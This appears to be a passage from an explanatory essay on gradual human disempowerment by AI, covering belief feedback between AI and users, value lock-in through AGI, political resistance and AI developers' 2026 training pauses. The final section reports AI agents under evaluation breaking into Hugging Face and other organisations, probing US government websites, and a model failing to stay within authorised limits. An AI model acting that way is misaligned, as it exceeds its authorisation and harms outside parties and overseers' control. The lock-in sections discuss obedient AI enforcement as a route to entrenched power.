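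Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users, who all estimate an unknown number. This could be the average cost of repairing a flooded kitchen. Users make new but imperfect observations in every round. The AI combines the users' beliefs, giving their stated confidence a weight of λ₁. Each user then adds the AI's belief to their own evidence with a weight of λ₂. One trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the old confidence by

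(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this number is below 1, the echo fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows faster than new evidence arrives, so the group becomes increasingly certain of a figure based mainly on its earliest observations. With 100 users, weights of 0.1 make the number exactly 1, the highest value at which the group still learns the truth. Weights of 0.2 make it 4, and after ten round trips the first observations are counted about a million times.

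This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the model counts any estimate that fails to converge on the exact truth as false. If single observations are typically wrong by £1,000, the errors in 100 users' early observations largely cancel out, and with weights of 0.2 the group would typically settle within about £100 of the true cost. The greater danger is that the group would stop learning. If repair costs later doubled, its estimate would hardly change. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, so the condition does not automatically hold for a model with millions of users.

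They next used a small language model to simulate 100 people. These people held views on contested topics from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that could see everyone's views. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. However, the same model played both the people and the authority, and the people received no new facts, so the result may reflect how that model behaves when told to trust an expert.

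Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. They scored how varied the ideas in users' messages were, from 0 if all were identical to 1 if all were unrelated, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the feedback exists, variety should start to fall faster, or rise more slowly, when a model version trained on newer human data replaces an old one. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could test.

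Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, messages about these subjects became less varied among users of GPT-4 but more varied among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users and adjusted for other influences, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes. Only two of those results were statistically significant, and the result for their main measure was not.

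A new version can also change what people use it for. Someone who starts asking mostly about one subject will send less varied messages even if their beliefs stay the same. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why variety fell. The data are reasonable evidence that something changed when new versions arrived, but they do not show that users' beliefs converged or that such a change would be irreversible.

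### Preserving values on purpose

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone wanting it, but Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers people who want their values to last. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. The paper argues that people could use AGI to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

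Finnveden and colleagues use "lock-in" more broadly than economists do. They call a feature of society locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. A law that a ruler could change but never will would count as locked in.

The philosopher William MacAskill develops the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose a world government wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the text, and builds police and military AI that obeys it. It stores copies of the original AGI in many places. When later versions might have drifted from their purpose as they learned new things, the government restarts an original copy and has it check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the framers of the American constitution what they meant instead of relying on judges to interpret it.

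Copying errors would be a minor obstacle. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of getting a particular digit wrong, independently of the others, a majority of 11 copies will get that digit wrong only about once in two billion cases. A single disaster could still destroy many copies together, so the government would keep them far apart.

The two papers then go through the things that have ended regimes and changed values in the past, and ask what could remove them.

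| Past cause of change | What might remove it |
|---|---|
| Invasion, or the example of a more successful neighbour | A world government; for invasion alone, technology that makes territory very easy to defend |
| Leaders grow old and die | Much longer lives, or AGI, which does not age |
| New generations have different values | People choose the values of their children and of the AI they build |
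| New technology upsets the balance of power | Society has already invented nearly everything it can |
| Revolt, or soldiers who refuse orders | AI police and armies that do not refuse |

Removing one of these causes may achieve little while the others remain. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. They also cite Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Longer lives might therefore do more to preserve a regime's beliefs than to extend one person's rule.

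Permanence is a demanding standard. An institution with a one in a thousand chance of collapsing each year has even odds of lasting about 700 years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it would need to reduce that annual chance to about one in 1.4 million, and no human institution has come close to showing that it can.

MacAskill answers that rulers don't need to start with that degree of security. They could use ten secure years to develop the means of staying for another twenty, then use those to secure another forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, and the risk halves with each period they survive. They would then have an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent in every period, they would be certain to lose power eventually. The argument therefore depends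 on whether rulers can keep reducing the risk quickly enough.

He also rejects the idea that constant change in the past means constant change in the future. A roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. In Arthur's model, the lead between two products similarly wanders until it reaches an absorbing barrier. If society has any chance each year of entering a state that it cannot or will not leave, it will probably enter one eventually. But the comparison assumes that such a state exists, which is the point in dispute.

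Both papers discuss long time spans but qualify their claims. Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that extreme stability is feasible, and do not estimate how likely people are to choose it. They are less sure that an AGI's values would stay fixed as it learned, and accept that an institution might have to forbid some philosophical enquiry to be safe. MacAskill says he is not confident that the events he describes will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to plan for. Some permanent lock-in might also be good, such as a lasting ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation.

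### Resistance and differences between countries

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows or reverses it. People who lose work or status form unions and parties, vote, strike and sometimes riot. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. AI now threatens many skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did.

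The historical examples also show the limits of resistance. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, and textile factories kept their machines. A strike works because employers need the strikers, so it would lose its force if AI could replace them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to make protest harder. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed if it comes early.

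Jedlička thinks the expected arrival of very powerful AI might provoke a political reaction large enough to redirect its development before it arrives. He calls this a "social singularity". A prediction of disempowerment could then prove false because people acted on it, much as a flood forecast can lead people to build a wall. He does not estimate how likely this is, and he allows that disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt.

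The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government controls both companies and public debate more tightly. Jedlička expects these differences to produce several paths rather than one worldwide slide. Even if most countries handed government over to AI, a single country that kept human officials would preserve a working alternative and the people who knew how to run it. Hospitals in Australia and New Zealand similarly preserved an alternative when they held back from tight blood-sugar control.

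Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force adoption, because a country that held back might lose ground economically or militarily. By MacAskill's argument about defence, future technology that made territory very easy to defend could protect a cruel government indefinitely, but it could also protect a country that chose to keep people in charge.

### Could AI help people change course?

*Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists another objection, which is that if people avoid the other dangers of advanced AI, capable systems may help them solve this one too. AI could warn of harm early, work out compromises and do much of the technical work of replacing an old system.

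It could also make promises more reliable. The two insurers could not trust each other to give up their advertising software, because each would gain £2 million by breaking its promise. Suppose both let an AI system monitor their advertising and automatically charge either firm £3 million for using the software. Each firm would then do better by giving up the software, whatever its rival did, so both would return to their original profit. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could solve commitment problems between countries in a similar way, if both sides could verify what the system was designed to do.

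But a reliable promise can also preserve a bad agreement. Two governments could use such promises to divide the world between them and prevent each other from ever reconsidering. People would also have to agree on what they wanted before AI could help them get it. Firms that profit from the current arrangement would have AI advisers too. And a company that could change vendors cheaply would still depend on AI.

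Past corrections are the strongest reason to doubt that lock-in could become permanent. Societies have abolished practices that once seemed fixed, and many regimes whose leaders expected them to last for centuries fell within decades, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted twelve years.

Jedlička himself warns against relying on this record, since only societies that survived their mistakes can describe them. Finnveden and colleagues go further and argue that past changes came from causes such as death and invasion, which AGI might remove. This reply is coherent, but it makes their claim very hard to test, because no past failure of a regime can count heavily against it. The best evidence available now would be about smaller steps, such as whether organisations can still change course when competition discourages it.

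### Pauses and pledges by AI developers

AI developers provided a small test of this kind in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, until 28 August. After its own models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

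In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

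These decisions are evidence that a company in a race can sometimes stop. They delayed work the companies wanted to do, and shelving a model presumably meant giving up some sales. Jedlička's negative feedback therefore exists, at least inside firms and after an obvious failure.

Anthropic's formal commitments, by contrast, became weaker. In February, Semafor reported that the company's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Its reasoning resembles the insurer's, since a firm that stops alone may simply lose the market to its rival. Yet Anthropic paused part of its training six months later, so the weaker pledge did not rule out restraint.

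In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first on its own. The other two need other companies or governments to agree, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

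The summer's pauses lasted weeks, covered only part of each company's work and followed conspicuous break-ins. Gradual disempowerment would produce few such warnings, because a company that replaced one more reviewer with AI would usually notice only a lower wage bill. A harder test would be whether a developer stays paused while a competitor overtakes it, or whether a government that wants people to retain control keeps them in jobs that AI can do more cheaply.
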